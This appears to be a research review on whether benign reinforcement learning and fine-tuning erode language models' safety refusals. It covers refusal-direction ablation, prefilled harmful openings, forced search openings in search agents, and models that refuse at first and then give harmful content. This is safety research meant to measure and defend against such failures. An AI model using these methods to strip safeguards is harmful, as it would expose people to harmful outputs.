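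However, the control also included harmful prompts. In each step, 16 of the 64 prompts were plain harmful requests from HarmBench. In some runs, the model lost reward for answering these. In others, a judge scored its responses against the written rules. Either way, training on a quarter of the prompts directly encouraged the model to keep refusing.

Penalising answers to ordinary harmful requests can strongly suppress them. In a separate run, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded harmful answers only when the request began with a paragraph in which the user claimed to be one of the model's graders. Midway through training, the model also answered up to a third of harmful requests without that paragraph. By the end, it answered under 1 per cent of these, compared with 96 per cent of those with the paragraph. The penalty probably reversed the early spillover, so we can't tell from the low answer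 rate on ordinary harmful requests in the control what would have happened without the penalty.

The harmful requests written as maths problems are more informative, because the control's training data had none of them. The rule-trained models had almost never answered these requests before, so a rise to about 8 per cent is a small but real change. One explanation is that the models applied what they learned from the harmless prompts. Some of these were also rewritten as maths problems, and many were borderline requests that only looked harmful. A model rewarded for helpfulness learned to answer such prompts fully, and could have started answering harmful requests written in the same style.

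Another explanation is that further training undid some of the effect of the earlier rule training. Khursheed and colleagues trained one model on the same rules without the rule against harm, and it too answered fewer than 1 per cent of harmful requests in maths form before the RL began. The initial improvement therefore didn't depend on that rule. It may have been a side effect of the training process that almost any later training might weaken. Running RL on ordinary maths and code alone, from the same starting models, would help to separate the two explanations and would also be a proper benign-only test.

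### What separates the results

The biggest changes all occurred in models that had never learned to refuse reliably. In the OLMo 3 models trained directly from the base model, the SORRY-Bench rate ranged from 29 points below the starting rate to 17 points above it. In the chat models from both studies, rates changed by at most about 6 points after RL on any main benchmark when a general harmfulness judge scored the answers.

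But part of this contrast comes from measuring in percentage points. As in the earlier worked example, the same proportional change in odds moves a rate much further when it starts near 50 per cent than near zero. After maths training, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, a chat model that had rarely given harmful answers, had 1.7 times its earlier odds of answering harmfully on BeaverTails. After general chat training, the OLMo 3 base model had 2.0 times its earlier odds on SORRY-Bench. Measured in odds, the effect on Qwen was almost as large as the effect on OLMo 3.

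The kind of reward also seems to matter. The clearest increases in OLMo 3 followed training that favoured generally better or more complete answers, as in preference tuning and general chat. Training that rewarded only correct maths or working code had smaller and less consistent effects. This roughly matches what the gradient-similarity argument predicts for prompts that a chat model rarely refuses. The main exception is the Qwen result on BeaverTails, which is worth repeating with several training runs.

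The effect of run length is harder to assess because the studies rarely compare the same model at several points in training. A short run that leaves refusals unchanged may have been too weak to change them. Latif and colleagues used GRPO to make a reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, safer. Of the 1,000 training prompts, 800 were harmful, and the model was rewarded for refusing them. After 150 steps, the harmful-answer rate had fallen only from 15.4 to 15.2 per cent. This may be because the model had a safety instruction in its prompt during training but not during the test. Still, if direct training on harmful prompts can leave the rate almost unchanged, a similar result after a short run on maths isn't strong evidence that refusals are robust.

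A good experiment would include a second run that uses the same settings but trains on harmful prompts, to show that the training is strong enough to change refusal rates at all. The released OLMo models also make it possible to test the effect of run length without new training. The 32-billion-parameter Think model trained for 750 steps of RL, and version 3.1 continued the same run to 2,300 steps, with performance still improving. Anyone could give both versions the same harmful prompts. The training data may not be strictly benign, but the comparison would show whether three times as much RL makes a difference.

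Finally, the way researchers count harmful answers can reverse a result. VibeThinker-3B is a Qwen2.5 chat model that went through several kinds of reasoning training, so comparing it with the original doesn't isolate the effect of RL. On AILuminate, 18.3 per cent of VibeThinker's final answers were harmful, compared with 15.5 per cent for the Qwen model. However, VibeThinker produced a final answer for only 63.8 per cent of the prompts. As a share of all prompts, its harmful answers come to 11.7 per cent, which makes it look safer than the Qwen model.

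Rewording the requests has a similar effect. On the original SORRY-Bench prompts, the benchmark's judge found that VibeThinker fulfilled 38.5 per cent of requests and the Qwen model 28.2 per cent. When the same requests were reworded or encoded in 20 different ways, Qwen fulfilled more on average, at 38.0 per cent compared with 29.0 per cent for VibeThinker. Some of those low scores may be because the model failed to understand an encoded request or to finish its answer. Any comparison before and after RL should count refusals, harmful answers and unfinished answers separately, and include both plain and reworded requests.

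## How models separately represent harm and refusal

To refuse a harmful request, a model must represent the request as harmful in its activations, and that representation must make refusal more likely. Training could damage either the representation or its effect on refusal. Refusal rates can't show which was damaged, because the model gives harmful answers in both cases. To tell the two apart, researchers look for directions in the activations that correspond to harm and to refusal.

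### Finding and testing a direction

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers for every token, called an activation. To find a direction, researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through the model, average the activations of each set at the same layer and token position, and subtract:

$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The difference shows only that the two sets of activations differ on average. To test whether it affects behaviour, researchers change the activations while the model runs. They add r to the activations on harmless prompts, or remove it on harmful ones:

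$$x' = x + r \qquad\text{or}\qquad x' = x - (x \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The second formula removes only the part of the activation that lies along r. If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), r would be (2, 0), and the formula would change an activation of (3, 1) to (0, 1).

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) identified a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They extracted candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and kept the best one for each model. Adding that direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests. For Qwen 7B, removal raised the attack success rate on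 the HarmBench benchmark from 7.0 to 79.2 per cent. For Llama 2 7B, the rate after removal was 79.9 per cent without the default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, but only 22.6 per cent with it.

General knowledge and maths scores hardly changed in most of the models. A developer who tracked only those scores during RL could therefore miss a near-total loss of refusals.

### Several directions, one control

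Later work has confirmed that a single direction can strongly control refusal, but has also found that models have more than one such direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks the model can't do. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Yet adding any of them made the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal.

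Removing directions gave a less uniform picture. The table shows the share of refusals of harmful prompts that disappeared.

| Model | Directions from one kind of refusal | Direction from all 11 kinds mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.9–73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1–39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0–14.1% | 81.1% |

Joad and colleagues also write that removing a safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the low figures for Gemma unless the two tests differed. They explain the overall pattern by proposing that all kinds of refusal share a core of features, with more specialised features for particular topics and styles. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) likewise found families of directions that can each control refusal.

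These extra directions don't seem to act as backups. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) disabled refusal in four models by removing one direction from each. Six kinds of jailbreak also weakened that direction, by up to 83 per cent. Training can reduce this dependence on a single direction. When Coalson and Hong trained models to refuse with the known refusal directions switched off, the models had to learn new ones, and the average success rate of the six jailbreaks fell to 1.6 per cent.

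If a model depends on a single control, benign-only RL could do a lot of damage by weakening it alone, but an arbitrary change is unlikely to affect it much. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) bounds how closely a random vector is likely to align with any given direction. With 4,096 dimensions, a common size for 8-billion-parameter models, the cosine similarity is within 0.05 of zero at least 98.8 per cent of the time. Training updates aren't random, so this is only a baseline. The danger comes from updates that use features the refusal direction also depends on.

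### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, 2025) tried to separate harm from refusal in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply begins.

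Harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused showed whether the activations tracked harm or refusal. At the end of the request, the activations grouped by harm, so those for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests. The activations for these accepted requests resembled those for harmless requests at the end of the template, where grouping depended on whether the model was about to refuse. Deleting the template tokens after the request also cut the refusal rate on harmful requests, from 96 to 59 per cent in Llama 3 and by smaller amounts in the other two models.

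Zhao and colleagues then extracted a harm direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish the two directions. The team instead asked the model whether a request could cause harm, to be answered with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, Qwen2 normally answered "No". Adding the harm direction switched the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No". Subtracting the refusal direction tended to produce "Certainly". If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have produced "Certainly" and subtracting it should have left the answer at "No".

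This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, although the test wasn't perfectly matched because the team added the refusal direction to every input token but the harm direction only to the tokens before the question. "No" can also be an ordinary answer rather than a refusal, so the refusal direction may partly represent negative replies in general.

In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions was about 0.1, much lower than the 0.57 between the refusal direction and the activations of refused requests. Random vectors with as many dimensions would overlap far less, but activations aren't random, so even unrelated directions may overlap this much.

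In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a different method and found a similar separation that depended on layer depth. In early layers, their harm and refusal directions were strongly opposed, with a similarity of about −0.9. In deep layers, the similarity was close to that of random vectors. They also strengthened the harm direction on 100 ambiguous prompts. When the models then read a prompt as harmful, Mistral and Qwen refused about 93 per cent of the time, while Llama refused less than 10 per cent of the time and mostly produced harmful content with a warning attached. Recognising harm therefore seems to lead to refusal more reliably in some models than in others, and the paper's claim that the harm direction changes understanding without triggering refusal fits Llama much better than Mistral or Qwen.

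### How the link could weaken

A toy model shows why this matters for RL. Let h be the strength of the harm signal, which is 1 for a plainly harmful request and 0 for a maths problem. The model refuses with probability

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a h - c)}}$$

where a is how strongly the harm signal drives refusal and c is a general reluctance to refuse. With a = 8 and c = 4, the model refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests and 2 per cent of maths problems. If a falls to 5, it refuses only 73 per cent of harmful requests but still 2 per cent of maths problems. The harm signal h is the same as before, so asking the model whether a request is harmful would reveal nothing wrong.

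The toy model also shows which training prompts put pressure on the link. Differentiating the log-probability of answering gives

$$\frac{\partial \log(1-q)}{\partial a} = -q\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial \log(1-q)}{\partial c} = q$$

This agrees with the earlier result from gradient similarity. Rewarding answers to borderline prompts weakens the link directly, while training on ordinary maths problems, where q and h are both close to 0, barely changes a or c. But in a real network the link isn't a separate number, so maths training could still change it as a side effect.

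One possible explanation, suggested earlier, is that discouraging a model from giving up on hard problems also weakens its safety refusals. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) offers some evidence against this. It extracted a direction for responding appropriately to maths and coding questions that have no valid answer, and found that its similarity to safety refusal was only 0.08. But Joad and colleagues found that adding directions from incomplete or unsupported requests also made models refuse harmful ones. The two kinds of refusal may start separately and join later in the network.

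Supervised fine-tuning has caused the kind of damage that the toy model describes. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm signal at the end of those requests hardly changed. The models' original internal distinction between refusing and accepting also largely survived. This shows that training can make a model accept harmful requests while it still recognises them as harmful. Because the training data was openly harmful, the study doesn't show that maths training has the same effect.

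### Drift under supervised fine-tuning

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) give the clearest measurements of how benign training moves the refusal direction. They fine-tuned three chat models for ten passes on 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 general dialogues. After each stage, they re-extracted the refusal direction and compared it with the original. It moved in all three models, most sharply during the first pass, with consistently strong drift in the deeper layers.

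To test whether the drift caused harm, the researchers added a penalty for changing how far the activations on the training examples extended along the original refusal direction. In the version shown here, the penalty was strong at the start of training and then switched off. The figures are the share of harmful requests the model answered without a refusal phrase, averaged over two sets of plain requests and four kinds of jailbreak.

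| Model | Before training | After ordinary SFT | After SFT with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 33.5% |

Task accuracy was about the same with and without the penalty. The penalty protected refusals surprisingly well even though it was computed only on benign examples, whereas a KL penalty on benign prompts has no such direct effect. This suggests that some of the damage passes through a feature that benign and harmful prompts share. However, a strong early penalty also restricts learning in other ways. Applying the same penalty along an unrelated direction would show how much of the protection depends on this specific direction.

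Jailbreaks account for much of the rise. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama 2's score rose from 1.03 to 2.02 on one set of plain requests and from 1.01 to 4.29 on one set of jailbreaks. Supervised maths training can cause this damage without any general chat data, since fine-tuning the same model on only GSM8K raised the average share of answers without a refusal phrase from 6.1 to 51.4 per cent.

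Drift in the refusal direction is hard to interpret from the angle alone. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that a refusal direction extracted repeatedly during fine-tuning was very unstable and often failed tests of whether adding or removing it changed refusal. Some measured drift may therefore come from a poor estimate of the direction.

The refusal direction can also rotate a lot without refusals becoming weaker. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used different methods to train three base models to refuse, and each method produced a different refusal direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, training on written safety reasoning produced a clearly different direction from a form of preference tuning, but both reduced the rate of successful attacks on the StrongREJECT benchmark, from 65.5 per cent to 6.7 and 1.2 per cent respectively. The preference tuning used a different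 set of prompts, so the training method may not explain the whole difference in direction.

Conversely, refusals can weaken while the refusal direction stays the same. *RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes rotation of the refusal region from two other changes. Activations on harmful prompts may move out of the region or close to its edge, where a small disturbance can push them out. A model with activations near the edge could still refuse plain harmful requests but comply with jailbreaks. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes more informative measurements. At each checkpoint, it records the direction's length and angle, then removes the direction and measures how much the refusal rate falls.

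### Drift under reinforcement learning

These SFT results may not hold for RL, which usually changes a model much less. Cho and colleagues found small changes in the answers of RL-trained chat models, but they didn't measure those models' activations, so their results don't show whether the refusal direction moved. *RL's Razor* did compare activations, and its results make a large rotation of the refusal direction less likely. However, the comparison used Wikipedia paragraphs, which would barely activate a refusal feature.

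Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, found that RL changed behaviour while leaving the internal geometry of safety largely in place. They rewarded harmful compliance, so their result shows only that this can happen, and RL on harmless tasks alone may not have the same effect. Still, an unchanged refusal direction would be only weak evidence that a model still refuses harmful requests.

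### What a direction can't establish

Low similarity between the harm and refusal directions shows that the model represents harm and refusal differently, but not that training can change one without affecting the other. Even if the two directions are orthogonal, the harm signal at the end of a request may well produce the refusal signal a few tokens later.

Adding a direction can also push activations well outside their normal range, which weakens it as a test. At the strengths Joad and colleagues report, most of the directions made the models refuse over 90 per cent of benign prompts. This shows that these directions can cause refusals, but it is weak evidence of why a model refuses a particular request in ordinary use. Removing a direction tests this more directly, but it can't rule out mechanisms that aren't linear in the activations.

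Most of these experiments also used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may have more backup mechanisms. Even if a direction controls refusal, RL on only harmless tasks could weaken refusals in some other way. To show that RL weakens refusals by changing the signal along that direction, researchers would need to restore the original signal in the trained model and check that the lost refusals return.

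## Changes in how a response begins

If a chat model's refusals depend mostly on the first few words of its response, further training could weaken them just by changing how its responses begin. A model that starts every response with a web search or a long worked solution might pass the point where it would have refused, even though it still detects that the request is harmful.

Suppose a model opens its response to a harmful prompt with a refusal with probability ρ. The chance of a harmful answer is then

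$$P(\text{harmful}) = \rho\, h_R + (1-\rho)\, h_N$$

where h_R is the chance of a harmful answer after a refusing opening and h_N is the chance after any other opening. This formula holds for every model. The first-words account adds that h_R is close to zero and that later training mainly changes ρ. If h_R is zero and h_N is 50 per cent, a fall in ρ from 98 to 90 per cent raises the harmful-answer rate from 1 to 5 per cent.

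### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call safety training "shallow" if it mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. They tested Llama 2 and Gemma models on 330 harmful instructions. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model began with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1 per cent of the time. The base version gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the instructions. When the researchers made it begin with a refusal, that rate fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent, depending on the phrase. In ordinary text, people rarely refuse a request and then fulfil it, and the base model had already learned this pattern. Safety training can therefore prevent many harmful answers by changing only the opening.

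When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, a chat model's rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to 42.1 per cent. With 40 tokens, it reached 57.0 per cent. They think this happens because of how developers train models to refuse. People don't write example responses that start to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses at once never produces a harmful opening, so it can't learn from the reward how to recover from one.

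Harmless training should also easily disturb shallow refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both chat models on three ordinary datasets. They repeated the training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and made that penalty much stronger on the first five tokens than on later ones. Before training, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 1.5 per cent of the instructions and Gemma to 1.8 per cent.

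| Training data | Llama 2, ordinary SFT | Llama 2, penalty on first tokens | Gemma, ordinary SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| GSM8K maths problems | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

The penalty prevented most of the damage to Llama 2, although the researchers computed it only on harmless examples, as Du and colleagues did with their penalty on the refusal direction. It also lowered Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K from 41.7 to 37.4 per cent.

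Gemma hardly changed under any of this training, so shallow refusals aren't always fragile. The small effect of GSM8K on Llama 2 isn't comparable with Du and colleagues' much larger figure, because theirs counted every answer without a refusal phrase and included jailbreaks.

Format alone is a poor guide to which harmless data will damage a model's safety. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) searched for the harmless examples most likely to cause damage and found that many were lists or maths problems. But in a follow-up with randomly chosen examples of each format, the results varied considerably between runs and depended on which maths questions were in the sample.

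The training described so far is supervised, which teaches the model to copy the openings in its examples. In reinforcement learning, if right and wrong maths solutions share an opening, the updates to that opening tend to cancel out. But a reward for using a particular format can directly favour one opening over another.

### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models rarely begin a response with a refusal because they write out their thoughts first. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared each of three such models with an ordinary chat model from the same family. The reasoning models had 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters and had learned to reason by imitating the outputs of the larger model DeepSeek-R1. While the models read harmful prompts, the refusal signal in their activations was fairly similar across the two types. At the first generated token, it dropped sharply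 in the reasoning models but stayed strong in the chat models.

To test whether this mattered, the team made the two smaller reasoning models begin their responses with a single word about safety. The harmful-answer rate on StrongREJECT fell from 49.2 to 20.1 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.4 to 4.5 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter one. Adding the refusal signal only at the first token had a similar effect. This is good evidence that the start of a response can change whether the answer is harmful, though a word about safety also gives the model a new topic to reason about.

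However, these two models normally began nearly all their responses to harmful prompts with words like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they went on to refuse, so the first word is a poor guide to whether a reasoning model will comply. The 8-billion-parameter model's refusal signal also dropped noticeably on harmless prompts, so part of the drop on harmful prompts may just reflect the start of reasoning.

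The first full sentence can be much more informative. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, selected 32 prompts on which a model's reasoning determined whether it refused. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and let the model finish it ten times. For the same 8-billion-parameter model, the outcome was often settled after one sentence. In one example, two openings began with the same words but described the request differently. The average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1 when the opening presented the request as something the model itself was trying to work out, and 0.00 when it said that someone else was asking.

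In gpt-oss-20b, whose reinforcement learning included safety training, the outcome was settled more gradually during the reasoning. The first-words account may therefore fit models trained to imitate another model's reasoning better than it fits models trained by reinforcement learning. Both results cover only prompts that the researchers chose because the outcome varied, and the two models differ in much more than their training method.

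### A trained link between frozen models

Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, changed how a model began its responses. They connected two chat models with a small trainable network, called a link, that turns the first model's activations into inputs for the second. They trained only the link, not the models, using supervised learning on maths problems. Harmfulness scores averaged 31.1 out of 100 across four benchmarks, compared with 4.4 when the models exchanged text messages.

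The second model began with a refusing token with probability 0.82 on its own and 0.29 with the trained link. It could still refuse. Making it start with "Sorry" lowered the harmfulness score from 31.1 to 1.6, and making it start with a five-token refusal phrase lowered the score to zero.

We can use these figures to roughly test the first-words account. The second model on its own had a harmfulness score of 9.0. If we treat this as the percentage of answers that were harmful and assume that no harmful answer followed a refusing opening, h_N is 9.0/0.18, or 50 per cent. A fall in ρ to 0.29 should then raise the rate of harmful answers to about 36 per cent, which is close to the observed score of 31.1.

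The account fits an untrained link less well. The probability of a refusing first token was 0.943, so at most 5.7 per cent of answers should have been harmful, but the score was 8.5. Some harmful answers may have followed a refusing opening. The measurement could also be inaccurate, because a token such as "I" can begin either a refusal or a helpful answer.

Huzaifa and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on harmless maths problems to train links, starting from the same untrained links. The table shows the average harmfulness scores for three arrangements of models.

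| Arrangement | Text messages | Supervised link | Link trained by RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | 4.4 | 31.1 | 7.9 |
| Three models in a chain | 3.2 | 31.7 | 19.6 |
| Two experts and a summariser | 12.5 | 20.8 | 5.7 |

In all three arrangements, reinforcement learning led to less harm and higher MATH500 accuracy than supervised training, so weaker learning can't explain the difference in harm. With two models, the harm score after reinforcement learning was slightly below the untrained link's 8.5, so the training seems to have done no damage. The chain's result is less reassuring, because its harm score was well above the score with text messages. Testing the chain with untrained links would show how much of that rise came from the training. The models were frozen, so these results don't show what would happen if the same training updated them.

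### Search agents that still refuse

Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search is Unsafe*, studied reinforcement learning that updates the whole model and explicitly rewards a new kind of behaviour. In the original paper and a 2026 revision, they trained chat versions of Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion) to answer questions with a search tool. The questions came from HotpotQA, where answers require several facts, and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The reward depended mainly on whether the model's final answer matched the known one.

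The team trained models with both GRPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm that compares each response with a learned prediction of its reward. They gave the trained models 299 harmful requests. A judge model scored from 0 to 100 how firmly each response refused, how safe the response was and how safe each search query was. In a check on 100 responses, its scores correlated well with human ones but tended to be slightly higher.

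Under ordinary prompts, the models still refused harmful requests after training. With a search tool limited to Wikipedia, the refusal score rose from 91.8 to 92.5 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 96.2 to 97.1 for Llama. With live web search, Qwen's score fell from 95.8 to 91.1. Both models nearly always began with an explicit refusal. Qwen often went on to search for a safe alternative, such as the legal consequences of a crime it had refused to explain.

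The result was very different when the researchers forced the response to begin with a search. The ranges in the table cover two versions of this forced opening, and all scores for the trained models come from the Wikipedia setup.

| Model | Condition | Refusal | Answer safety | Search safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, before RL | Ordinary prompt | 91.8 | 92.5 | – |
| Qwen 7B, after RL | Ordinary prompt | 92.5 | 89.5 | 72.3 |
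| Qwen 7B, before RL | Forced search | 75.3 | 74.8 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 7B, after RL | Forced search | 71.8–76.7 | 65.4–73.1 | 22.7–29.4 |
| Llama 3B, before RL | Ordinary prompt | 96.2 | 96.9 | – |
| Llama 3B, after RL | Ordinary prompt | 97.1 | 96.2 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3B, before RL | Forced search | 79.2 | 78.1 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3B, after RL | Forced search | 74.0–79.3 | 70.9–73.2 | 12.6–13.5 |

When the trained models had to begin with a search, search safety fell by up to 68.6 per cent for Qwen (from 72.3 to 22.7) and up to 69.6 per cent for Llama (from 37.5 to 11.4, with web search). These figures compare each trained model with and without the forced search, so they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The starting models also produced harmful queries when they had to begin with a search. Compared with those models under the same condition, the trained models' search safety in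 the Wikipedia setup was roughly 21 to 39 per cent lower for Qwen and 40 to 44 per cent lower for Llama.

Reinforcement learning therefore made the queries clearly more harmful, but it explains only part of the main reported fall. It had little effect on refusals even with the forced opening, since the refusal scores before training lie within or close to the ranges after training. The answers became somewhat less safe. Yang and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and the starting models' scores may come from a different sample of requests, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence of a real change.

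Larger models had the same weakness. With web search and GRPO, the forced opening lowered the answer-safety score from 92.5 to 74.3 in the 14-billion-parameter model and from 97.8 to 85.5 in the 32-billion-parameter one. Even under ordinary prompts, the 14-billion-parameter model had a search-safety score of only 22.8 but a refusal score of 94.5, so a developer who checked only refusals would have missed its unsafe search queries.

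The forced opening can also occur outside the laboratory. A developer might tell a research assistant to search before answering so that it relies less on memory. Such an instruction lowered the trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answer safety from 89.5 to 64.9. The effect on Llama was smaller because it followed the instruction less than half the time.

### Why the reward favours queries that repeat the question

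Yang and colleagues gave a correct answer 1 point if the response followed the required sequence of reasoning, searching and answering, and 0.8 otherwise. A wrong answer that followed this sequence earned 0.2, or 0.3 if the search had found a passage containing the correct answer. The reward therefore favours searching, especially searches that find the answer.

Searching for a factual question itself, or for its next unanswered part, is often a good way to find the answer. The training questions are harmless, so these queries are too, and the reward doesn't depend on whether a query is safe. A model can learn to turn whatever the user asked into a query. Given an ordinary harmful prompt, the trained Qwen model first refuses and suggests a safe alternative, which gives it something harmless to search for. If it has to search first, it has only the harmful request to turn into a query.

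This partly fits the no-gradient argument, because harmless training left the usual refusals almost unchanged. But the training did change how the model continued after an opening it hardly ever chose on harmful prompts. In the formula, ρ stayed about the same under ordinary prompts while h_N probably rose. A test with ordinary prompts can't detect such a change, because the model almost always refuses instead of using that opening.

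GRPO may strengthen the search habit more than PPO does. Suppose GRPO samples five correct responses to a question, four that used search and one that answered from memory. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.08. Each response that searched gets an advantage of +0.5, and the one that didn't gets −2, so a difference of 0.2 in reward becomes a strong push towards searching. PPO doesn't rescale rewards within each group, so the same difference would usually have less influence. This mechanism is only plausible, and the experiments can't cleanly test it, because the GRPO runs allowed up to four searches per question while the PPO runs allowed two, and the learning rates differed.

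The search habit can develop quickly. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, the conference version of the work, reports damage after as few as 50 training steps. It also gives a larger figure, 82.4 per cent, for the fall in query safety. The original paper defines that figure as a share of the gap between the trained chat model and a model trained directly from a base model, so it isn't comparable with the percentages above.

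### The harmful-search direction

Yang and colleagues looked for a direction in the starting models' activations that separates harmful from harmless queries, measured at the point where a search begins. Steering Qwen towards the harmless end raised the number of safe queries from 78 to 158 out of 267. Many of the new queries were about the legal consequences or ethics of the request instead of how to carry it out. Steering Llama raised the number of safe queries from 57 to 132.

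The best direction for Qwen was almost perpendicular to its refusal direction. Steering along the refusal direction also produced queries that the judge rated as safe, but this was because the model wrote refusals into the search box. What the model searches for and whether it refuses therefore seem partly separate, which could explain why one changed so much more than the other.

During GRPO training, the models' activations moved towards the harmful end of the direction. By step 200, their projection onto that direction was about 2.5 times its starting value. Over the same period, the models answered more questions correctly, and their queries under the forced opening became more harmful.

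This is decent evidence that training strengthened something linked to harmful queries, but it doesn't show that the model became more inclined to cause harm. A model that repeats a harmful request produces a harmful query, so the direction may partly represent the habit of repeating the request. The team also measured the shift at layer 28 in Qwen and layer 24 in Llama, while steering worked best at layers 14 and 20.

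### A penalty that restored search safety

The same team used the direction to change the reward. At each training step, they cut the model's responses off where a search began and ran the text through a frozen copy of the starting model. They then measured how far the activation pointed towards the harmful end:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda \max\bigl(0,\; \hat h \cdot \hat d\bigr)$$

Here ĥ is the activation and d̂ is the harmful-search direction, both scaled to length 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. About 10 per cent of Qwen's queries on harmless questions and 14 per cent of Llama's fell on the harmful side, with an average projection of about 0.04. With λ set to 16, the typical penalty was about 0.64, which is large compared with the maximum task reward of 1. By step 50, fewer than 1 per cent of Qwen's queries on harmless questions triggered the penalty.

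After 200 steps with the penalty, Qwen scored 39.7 for search safety under the forced opening, compared with 37.0 for the starting model. Llama scored 24.8, compared with 22.5. Accuracy on harmless questions barely fell. The penalty prevented reinforcement learning from making the searches less safe, but the queries were still often harmful because the starting models were already vulnerable. Llama's refusal score was still lower than the starting model's, at 74.8 compared with 79.2.

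Yang and colleagues describe the method as needing only benign training data. The training was benign-only RL, since none of its prompts were harmful, but the penalty in the reward used a direction they built with 600 harmful prompts, keeping another 271 for testing. A developer couldn't construct this penalty from question-answering data alone.

To check that the specific direction mattered, the team repeated the training with a random direction and found no improvement. But none of the 30,016 training queries had a positive projection onto the random direction, so the penalty never applied. Reversing the direction's sign would have activated the penalty and made a much better control. It is also unclear how the penalty made queries safer, because it depends only on the text before the query, so two different queries after the same text would get the same penalty.

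*SafeSearch* (2025) takes a more direct approach by penalising search agents for unsafe queries. Without this penalty, the agents gave more harmful and less helpful answers. Rewarding only the safety of final answers encouraged the agents to refuse outright and search less. The agents could still produce harmful answers even when given only safe documents.

### When a refusing start is not enough

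In another version of the test, Yang and colleagues had the response begin with a short refusal and then go straight to a search. Qwen's answer safety still fell from 89.5 to 70.9, and its search safety from 72.3 to 46.0. Llama's answer safety fell from 96.2 to 81.5. According to the first-words account, the refusal should have kept the response safe. The refusal scores stayed above 92, at least partly because the judge scored the whole response, including the refusal the researchers had supplied.

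Opening with a simple word of agreement reduced Qwen's safety less than a forced search did. Its answer safety was 83.4 and its search safety 64.3, and it sometimes still refused after agreeing. So for this model, starting a search mattered more than whether the first words sounded like a refusal. A longer phrase of agreement lowered answer safety to 71.3, about as much as a forced search, but the search queries were much less harmful.

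Training can also teach a model to begin with a refusal and then comply. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on harmful examples and tested it on 110 harmful requests, which they grouped by the model's initial probability of refusing.

| Initial probability of refusing | Requests | Began with a refusal, then turned harmful |
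|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Of the 110 responses, 83 began with a refusal and then gave harmful content. h_R was very high, so a test of only the first words would have made the model look far safer than it was. The training data was openly harmful, and there is no comparable reason to expect reinforcement learning on maths or search to teach this pattern. But the result shows that training can break the link between an initial refusal and a safe answer, so researchers can't assume the link holds when they compare models before and after training.

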